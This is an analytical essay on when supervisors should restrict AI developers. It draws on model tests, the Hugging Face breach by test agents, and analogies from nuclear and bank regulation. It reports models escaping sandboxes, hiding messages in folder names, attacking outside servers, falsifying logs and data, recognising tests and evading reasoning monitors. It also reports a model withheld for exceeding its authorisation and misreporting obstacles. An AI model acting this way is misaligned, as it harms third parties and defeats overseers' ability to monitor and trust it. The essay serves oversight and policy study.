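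The replayed coding tasks are closer to normal work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had each model produce a new final response, and used an automatic monitor to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at that level and Astra 34 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

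Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks an act that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan. As with the jailbreak tests that found nothing, a count of zero only sets an upper limit on the true rate. Here that limit is about one in 18,000 with 95% confidence, which would allow up to about 550 cases in 10 million similar tasks.

Astra could well be better behaved at everyday work and worse in the situation UK AISI simulated. A supervisor relying on only one of these tests would conclude either that the risk had fallen or that it had more than quadrupled. Averaging the results would hide the problem, so the worst credible result should at least lead to further testing. Even together, the tests mainly cover failures that testers already know about, and the institute describes finding new kinds as an urgent and unsolved problem.

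### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are in a test. In one OpenAI training run, which the company reported with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the observed rate of misbehaviour is too low:

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-a)\,r + a\,q$$

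Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If the share of runs in which it recognises the test rises from 2% to 20.6%, the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, although the model has not improved.

Apollo found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of runs at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the first of these settings. Because Astra so often recognised the tests, Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them.

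The formula can help check whether recognition alone explains a low rate of misbehaviour. In Apollo's research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra had Sol's tendencies but never falsified data in the half of runs where it mentioned a test, its rate would have been about 18%, not 0.17%. For recognition alone to produce 0.17%, Astra would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs, including nearly all of those where it didn't mention one. Real improvement on this task seems more likely. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks also suggest improvement, since Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of recognising a test.

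Astra could still recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter reasoning that more often leaves out incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Transformer warns that a model with this combination of abilities would be very hard to monitor. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could be faking good behaviour, and that an unsafe model could pass many of OpenAI's tests even without faking. OpenAI replies that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the most destructive behaviour would be visible from the model's actions alone.

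A model can also look more dangerous than it is because it recognizes that it is in a test. In the UK simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it knows that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then took actions they weren't permitted to take. A model that is harmless only when it correctly judges whether its environment is real is still a risk to other people.

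### Improvement or concealment

Training can cause a related problem without deliberate deception. Developers can penalise only the misbehaviour they detect, so whatever they miss is more likely to survive. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and its developer's monitor catches 80 of those cases. If further training removes 90% of the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor catches and 10% of the kinds that it misses, the same test would then produce 8 cases that the monitor catches and 18 that it misses.

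| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught | 80 | 8 |
| Missed | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |
| Share caught | 80% | 31% |

The developer sees misbehaviour fall by 90%, but it has actually fallen by 74%. The monitor now misses most of the remaining misbehaviour, so the developer has a less accurate view of the model than before.

OpenAI's count of serious flags depends on how much the models' reasoning reveals, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. Astra had 34 flags, 47% of Sol's 73. If the monitor was less than 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra actually misbehaved more. Nothing suggests that the monitor was that much worse at catching Astra on these tasks, but Astra's reasoning is less revealing in general. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during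 training, which would have been the most obvious way to teach concealment. It is still investigating why Astra has become better at controlling what its reasoning contains.

A supervisor can reduce the ambiguity by testing the monitor as well as the model. Testers could plant known misbehaviour among ordinary tasks, measure what share the monitor catches, and divide the number of flags by that share to estimate the true number of cases. If the share falls sharply, the supervisor should stop treating a low count as reassuring. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate good behaviour. A public number for that limit would make a useful trigger because it would be reached before the monitor stopped detecting misbehaviour altogether.

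### OpenAI holds back a model

Evidence of this kind changed a release decision in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as an improved version that needed less human help, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become less inclined to avoid work but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version.

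OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra in October. The company claims that this model stays within scope and honestly discloses obstacles more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had by then briefly paused training its most capable systems, then resumed with their internet access cut off.

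GPT-6.2, which replaced the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Poor communication with users was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than that version, but OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra.

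The episode shows that a developer can act on a model's tendency to misbehave before the public is exposed to it, even at some commercial cost. It is less useful as a template for a trigger, because Jain described OpenAI's standard as extremely high but did not express it as a score. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a system card that reported UK AISI's 60 cases in 499 runs, and relied on filters and monitoring to contain the behaviour. Without a fixed threshold, an outsider cannot tell why one model passed and the other failed.

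### Should one clear case be enough?

UK AISI thought the behaviour in its July runs warranted attention simply because it was possible, sustained and new, which is close to the argument for a very sensitive trigger. The statistics support that argument. If Mythos 5 overstepped in only one run in 10,000 under those conditions, the chance of seeing at least one case in 43 runs would have been about 0.4%. A single case can therefore refute a claim that misbehaviour is extremely rare. If the model recognises tests, even thousands of clean runs can't establish that claim.

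One case cannot show how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison found the July attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had provided open internet access and disabled the filters. The fall from 12% to 0.4% under clearer instructions supports critics who say that tests can exaggerate the danger of ordinary use. But if a model can be expected to attack strangers when nothing stops it, then safety depends on its containment, and a supervisor has reason to inspect that containment. Developers also run models internally, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face.

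Critics also object to describing models in human terms. The headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) implies motives that nobody has established. OpenAI's own explanation was that the model did not stay within scope and communicated poorly. A legal trigger can mostly avoid this dispute by referring to acts that are a matter of record, such as contacting a system outside the agent's assignment or deleting data without approval. OpenAI's level 3 is closer to that standard than level 4, which requires a judgement about whether the model had a plan. Motive will still matter in some cases, since a false report could be an honest mistake.

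The objection about incentives is the hardest to answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000. A developer that tests it 100 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing a case, while one that tests it 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance:

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\% \qquad 1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If a single case of misbehavior triggered a heavy restriction, developers who test carefully would almost certainly face it, while careless ones would probably escape. The 2026 evidence cannot show how strongly developers would respond to such a rule, because OpenAI and UK AISI faced no automatic penalty for the results they published. Nearly all of that evidence came from tests that a developer or an invited outsider chose to run, so a supervisor would lose most evidence of this kind if those tests stopped.

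A supervisor could set the minimum number and type of runs itself, so that developers could not avoid restrictions by testing less. It could also ensure that the first response to a confirmed case imposed little burden on a developer with nothing to hide, so that penalties fell on developers for concealing cases rather than for finding them. A single well-documented act against an outside target would justify an independent review of the records, a repeat of the test under fixed conditions and tighter limits on the agent's internet access. A halt to release or training would require more evidence, such as the same behaviour in the repeated test or proof that the developer's monitor had missed it.

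## Incident and near-miss reports

Tests show how a model behaves in situations that someone has designed. Incidents also expose what the designers overlooked, such as a hidden route to the internet or an employee who dismisses an alarm. A count of incidents always lags the harm it records, because a company can report a break-in only after somebody notices it. But the fault that caused a small incident often remains afterward and can later cause a much larger one.

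The classic case comes from nuclear power. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. After the first event, an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

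### Scoring a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which supervises the country's reactors, converts near misses into probabilities through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take an event that a plant has reported and estimate how likely it was to end in core damage, given what had already failed. In the simplest case, they multiply the chances that each remaining protection would have failed too:

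$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator has a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven cooling pump has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 10% chance that the crew can't restore power in time. Multiplying these gives a one in 2,000 chance of core damage. If both generators had been available, and their failures were unrelated, the chance would have been one in 40,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. A real analysis covers many possible sequences of events and adds up the probabilities of those that end in core damage.

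These scores are much more informative than a count. A year with ten events at one in 100,000 each has a total of one in 10,000. A year with a single event at one in 200 is fifty times worse, but a supervisor who only counted events would think it safer.

The method has limits even for reactors. No US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, so nobody can check the scores against a series of accidents. A full analysis can also take many months, so the programme is better suited to finding recurring weaknesses than to triggering an emergency order.

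### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of whether near misses could serve as a trigger for restrictions on AI developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages.

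On 8 July agents used weaknesses in that server to reach the internet, and began leaving each other messages in the names of its folders. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face access codes exposed online and shared them. On 11 July agents tricked Hugging Face's servers into revealing internal credentials, and about 11 hours later were running their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

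The public heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Its staff could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but they did not know which model was behind it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

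Meanwhile, the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network. An alert there on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

Three researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed the scoring system would reject a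 flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for ready-made solutions, but agrees that impossible tasks mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

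OpenAI set the dates of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so what is known about those warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem at least three times before the breach. The table shows the number of days before 11 July, when Hugging Face's servers first revealed their credentials.

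| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | Days before the breach | What they did |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 46 | No restriction that stopped it |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network and using the package server as a message board | 14 | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package server | 6 | Rebuilt the server, blocked the known route and resumed tests on 7 July |
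| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | −8 | Stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face |

The May events closely resembled the July attack. In both, agents got out through the same package server, left notes for each other and misused Hugging Face accounts. On 26 May, agents in a different project used Hugging Face users' exposed access codes to create a repository on the site and run a program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led directly to the July breach.

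The earlier events may have helped cause the attack. OpenAI trained the experimental model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in this way, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. The timeline includes only alerts that preceded a breach, so it can't show how many similar alerts were not followed by one. GAO's 1991 study of weak banks had the same problem. Still, staff made an error of judgement on 27 June, when they traced the alert to agents misusing the server but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

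### What a nuclear-style score would need

Suppose that an analyst had tried to score the near miss of 5 July just before the tests resumed. A breach of an outside company would require the agents to find another way out, OpenAI to miss it, and the company's own defences to fail. If the analyst put these chances at 50%, 50% and 10%, the result would be

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.025$$

or one in 40. An analyst who trusted the repair and put the chance of another escape at 1% would get one in 2,000. On the NRC's scale, the higher figure would count as significant and the lower one would not, and in July nobody had the data to choose between them.

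The NRC's analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. They also measure an agreed outcome, and reactor designs change slowly. An AI developer may change its models and its test environment within weeks, and "severe harm" covers many outcomes.

A more basic difficulty is that a broken pump doesn't look for another way to fail. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

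$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

The agents also shared what they found, so hundreds of them could use a single discovery. Multiplying the failure rates of separate protections, as in the reactor example, would greatly understate the danger.

A supervisor could use a cruder version without probabilities, listing which protections have failed and which remain. By 5 July, agents had broken through their isolation from each other, the block on internet access and the access controls on the server. Only OpenAI's monitoring and the defences of outside companies remained. If a rule had required the test to stop after agents defeated two protections, and to resume only once someone outside the team had checked the rest, it would have applied before the breach.

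### The restrictions that followed

OpenAI itself imposed the restrictions that followed the attack. It stopped the tests on 20 July and ended all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July, six days after the alert that exposed the problem. If staff had taken the same steps at the same speed after the alert of 27 June, the model would have been out of use eight days before the breach. If they had started on 5 July, they would have finished on the day of the breach. Stopping the tests alone would have been much quicker, since that took about a day in July.

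OpenAI then began the two-week training pause that it also attributed to Astra's hacking ability. It stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. This pause and another brief one in the autumn came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", may still have been a leading indicator of something worse.

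The company also changed its rules for responding to alerts. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is the opposite of what happened in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the attack. The warning would also have been far shorter than the one staff had in May.

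### Rules that wait for harm

Most existing reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to tell a supervisor about the events of May and June. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the rules that were in place or emerging by April 2026 and found no binding AI rule that required companies to report near misses. They also built a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response, applied it to ten cases, and used the difficulties they had in applying it to identify four faults in current rules.

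The most serious fault for early warning is that rules usually require confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as treating the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the copy, and anyone who later sees the damage may be unable to connect it to the theft. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of international health rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. They would reserve this approach for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can observe both the danger and its result.

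Rules also tend to assess each incident alone. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, and one image might look like a moderate harm even though the total was severe. EU rules for banks' computer systems require companies to group incidents with the same cause. Such a rule would have helped at OpenAI, where the warnings of May, June and July all involved the same package server, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand why the message board mattered.

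Some legal definitions of an incident are too vague for a developer to apply, such as the EU's reference to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Others are precise but set a very high threshold. SB 53's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which would exclude a cyberattack that seriously affected 10,000 people without reaching either figure.

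Rules designed for single events work poorly for continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that responds to any such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal rise instead, much as banks do with fraud losses. This requires shared definitions and continuous measurement, but developers have not yet agreed on definitions and do not measure the harm continuously.

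Ten cases are enough to show that these gaps exist, but too few to show how often they matter. The researchers chose prominent incidents and classified them by their own judgement, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many false alarms earlier triggers would produce.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would remove the requirement of confirmed harm from most reports. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. It would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The text, published as Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

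| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The bill would give developers 72 hours to report. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June as a loss of control, the government would have known by 30 June, 11 days before the breach. A report of the administrator-level break-in found on 5 July would have arrived by 8 July, three days before the breach. But the bill doesn't make clear whether a model that gets around the limits of a test counts as a loss of control, and staff who thought the test could safely continue would probably not have reported it.

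The deception trigger is even harder to apply. At least 20% of the agents in the METR and Redwood investigation showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' aim was to fool the automatic scoring system rather than people. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and whether small-scale tests of the technique showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

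A report would also give the government information without giving it much power to act. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. The Secretary must first find in writing that a catastrophic risk is imminent. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing the agents had done by 5 July came close to that threshold, and even the completed attack on Hugging Face might not have justified an order.

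There are good reasons to make suspension difficult, since an order could cut off millions of customers and a politician could misuse the power against a company he disliked. But those reasons don't apply to halting one hacking test for a week, and the bill requires the same finding for narrow restrictions as for a full suspension. It therefore repeats the weakness of bank supervision before 2008, when supervisors received early warnings but restrictions became mandatory only after a much later signal. A better ladder of restrictions would let a report of lost control trigger an inspection and a short halt to the activity concerned, and reserve suspension for imminent catastrophe.

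A rival bill introduced on the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

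Neither bill had become law by the end of November. The sponsors were rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and on 19 November Trahan released a new summary but not the full text. According to the summary, stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies, but that the form of any AI legislation is unclear.

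### When reporting brings punishment

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and on how many of them a company finds and discloses:

$$\text{reports} = \text{incidents} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year and reports 20% of them. The next year it improves its safeguards and its monitoring, has 50 incidents and reports 80%. Its reports double from 20 to 40 although its incidents have halved. A trigger set at 30 reports would restrict the developer just as it became safer, and would give its rivals a reason to monitor less closely.

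The people who first see a dangerous event usually work for the developer, which has the least reason to publicise it. OpenAI published its detailed account of the attack in the same week that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena came before the account, so it was not a penalty for publishing, but other companies could still conclude that a frank account gives investigators useful evidence.

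Outside investigators feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, but the agreed scope at OpenAI left that out. A legal right to investigate would make outsiders less dependent on an invitation.

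Aviation faced the same problem after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report incidents and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. The US aviation regulator generally waives fines and licence suspensions for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. International rules require investigators of serious near misses to look for causes rather than assign blame.

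An AI version of aviation's protection for people who report incidents would have to cover companies as well as individuals, which is riskier. A pilot who reports a mistake gains little beyond avoiding a penalty, but a company might knowingly run a dangerous test and then report it to escape a fine. The protection should therefore cover prompt reports of unintended events and exclude recklessness. Employees also need protection from retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced lacked.

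Even with immunity from fines, companies would hide incidents if every report led to a long pause in training, because a pause can cost a developer far more than a fine. As with tests for misbehaviour, the first response to a report should be mild, such as requiring the developer to preserve the records and admit an investigator. The heavier penalties should be for concealing incidents.

That threat works only if a supervisor can detect concealment. Suppose that a developer reports 40 incidents, and that independent auditors search its records and find 30, of which it had reported 20. The developer seems to be reporting about two thirds of its incidents, so the true total would be about

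$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The true number of incidents is higher than estimated if the developer and the auditors tend to miss the same subtle cases. A fall in the share of auditor-found incidents that the developer had already reported would still be a much better reason to tighten supervision than a rise in the number of reports.

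## Ratings of management and signs of weak governance

A company that conceals incidents has a management problem, and bank examiners have tried for decades to measure such problems directly. They rate management from 1 (best) to 5 as one of the six parts of the CAMELS rating system, which also covers areas such as capital, earnings and liquidity. Some of the signs they look for, such as ignored criticism or a vacant risk officer's post, have close equivalents at AI developers.

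### How examiners rate management

A bank's management rating has traditionally covered oversight by the board and executives, pay policies, audits and internal controls, according to Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp*. Examiners also ask whether the bank could replace its senior managers and how it responds to criticism from auditors and supervisors. Under the current rules, they give management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating, which is not an average of the six component ratings.

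Poor ratings have legal consequences. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that a bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior executives. A bank may share an owner with an investment bank only if the bank is "well managed", which the law defines partly as having a composite rating of 1 or 2. US law already restricts banks based on examiners' judgement, even though prompt corrective action (PCA) uses only capital.

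GAO's 1991 study traced banks' troubles back to weak managers, so in theory ratings of management should give the earliest warning. But examiners had recorded serious problems with management at those banks less often than with earnings. Either many of the banks got into trouble under adequate managers, or examiners hesitated to criticise managers until the results were bad.

Jonathan Gould, who as Comptroller of the Currency heads the OCC, one of the three federal bank supervisors, suspects that the management rating adds little. He says it has historically reflected faults that examiners had already counted under other headings, according to Banking Dive. One way to test this is to add a term $\gamma M$ to the regression that GAO used to predict bank failures, where $M$ is the management rating and $\gamma$ is its weight. If Gould is right, $\gamma$ will be close to zero. Suppose instead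 that 1,000 banks have equally good finances, and examiners rate management 2 at 900 of them and 3, a worse rating, at the other 100. Within five years, 9 of the 900 fail and 8 of the 100 fail. The rating would then distinguish banks with a 1% risk of failure from banks with an 8% risk, which the financial ratios could not do, although 92 of the 100 banks with the worse rating would survive.

Outsiders can rarely run such a test because the ratings are confidential. Researchers affiliated with banking agencies have written most of the studies that use the ratings. The results are inconsistent, partly because the studies address different questions. Tarullo concludes that supervision as a whole has probably made banks safer, but the evidence that the management rating adds anything to the financial ratios remains indirect.

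### What examiners saw at the banks that failed in 2023

Examiners repeatedly criticized the two banks that failed in March 2023. GAO reviewed 16 findings that the Federal Reserve sent to Silicon Valley Bank from January 2018 onwards and 69 that the FDIC sent to Signature, and judged that examiners had generally communicated them clearly. Federal Reserve officials said Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

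But supervisors rated the bank satisfactory until 2022. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, they typically take enforcement action against a bank with a composite rating of 3 or worse, so the findings could accumulate without legal consequences while the rating stayed at 2. GAO found that neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDIC escalated its concerns quickly enough, and that faster action could have helped prevent the failures.

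Other signs of weak management were easy to see. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. When its own models showed too much liquidity and interest-rate risk, its managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the bank's practices. Tarullo writes that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine", but examiners did not respond quickly or firmly.

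He also criticises the examiners for focusing almost entirely on how the bank managed liquidity risk and neglecting how much of that risk it had. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, and rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds. Examiners can therefore review a bank's procedures for years and still underestimate the danger it is in.

GAO blamed part of the delay on the Federal Reserve's rules for escalation, which gave examiners ten factors to consider but often no measurable criteria. In a later review, GAO added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for governance and risk management under section 39, the companion to PCA. The same composite rating of 3 will probably lead to a formal enforcement action at the OCC, but generally to an informal one at the Federal Reserve.

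Federal Reserve officials defended examiners' discretion partly by arguing that specific criteria could leave little room to respond to new risks. GAO replied by citing a Bank for International Settlements report, which accepted that fixed rules can miss the risks of an unusual business model but argued that they ensure a minimum level of compliance and make the consequences predictable. A rule requiring action once overdue findings reached a set number would fit both positions, since examiners could still act sooner.

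Numerical criteria would also depend on honest findings. Examiners at two FDIC-supervised banks complained to GAO that agency managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them or had resisted dissenting views. Unlike the other supervisors, the FDIC had no formal process for consulting examiners before such changes, and it did not move the staff in charge of large banks to a new bank every few years. GAO recommended that it start rotating these staff, but the FDIC disagreed.

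### A plan to give management less weight

US supervisors have since moved towards relying less on management ratings. On 19 May 2026 the council that coordinates them, the FFIEC, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* sets out the main changes:

| | Current system | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| Management's part in the composite rating | Special consideration | No special consideration |
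| Depth of management and succession | A factor in the rating | Removed |
| Response to auditors and supervisors | A factor in the rating | Removed |
| Management rating of 3 or worse for weak risk management | No required financial threshold | Generally only if the weakness creates material financial risk |

Examiners could still give a 3 or worse for unreliable reporting, failure to protect assets or serious breaches of the law.

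The FFIEC wants to remove the factors that cover two of the clearest signs at Silicon Valley Bank, the missing risk officer and the slow response to examiners. The new threshold could also delay enforcement, because supervisors usually wait for a composite rating of 3. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that supervisors would no longer see clear signs of future trouble. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026), others object that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could replace examiners' forward-looking judgement.

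ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, wants examiners to concentrate on risks that materially affect a bank's finances rather than on its processes. Tarullo's account of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this view, since examiners there paid too little attention to the bank's finances. But they could have examined the finances more closely while still paying attention to the bank's lack of a risk officer.

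Banks asked supervisors to go further than the proposal, with sharper limits on downgrades and possibly an end to the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal does not define "material financial risk", its central term. The revision was meant to make ratings more predictable, but without a definition examiners would still have to use their judgement.

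Supervisors may also have fewer people to make those judgements. Tarullo cites an October 2025 news report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

### Warning signs at AI developers

AI developers have no CAMELS examiners, but outsiders can check some of their conduct against their promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise, so a trigger based on missed commitments would not apply to them. To cover them, a supervisor would first have to require a framework from every frontier developer.

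Late or missing test results are another sign. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The following month, it published a final framework that left out the earlier draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded on cyber tests. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced "would" with "may" in several promises.

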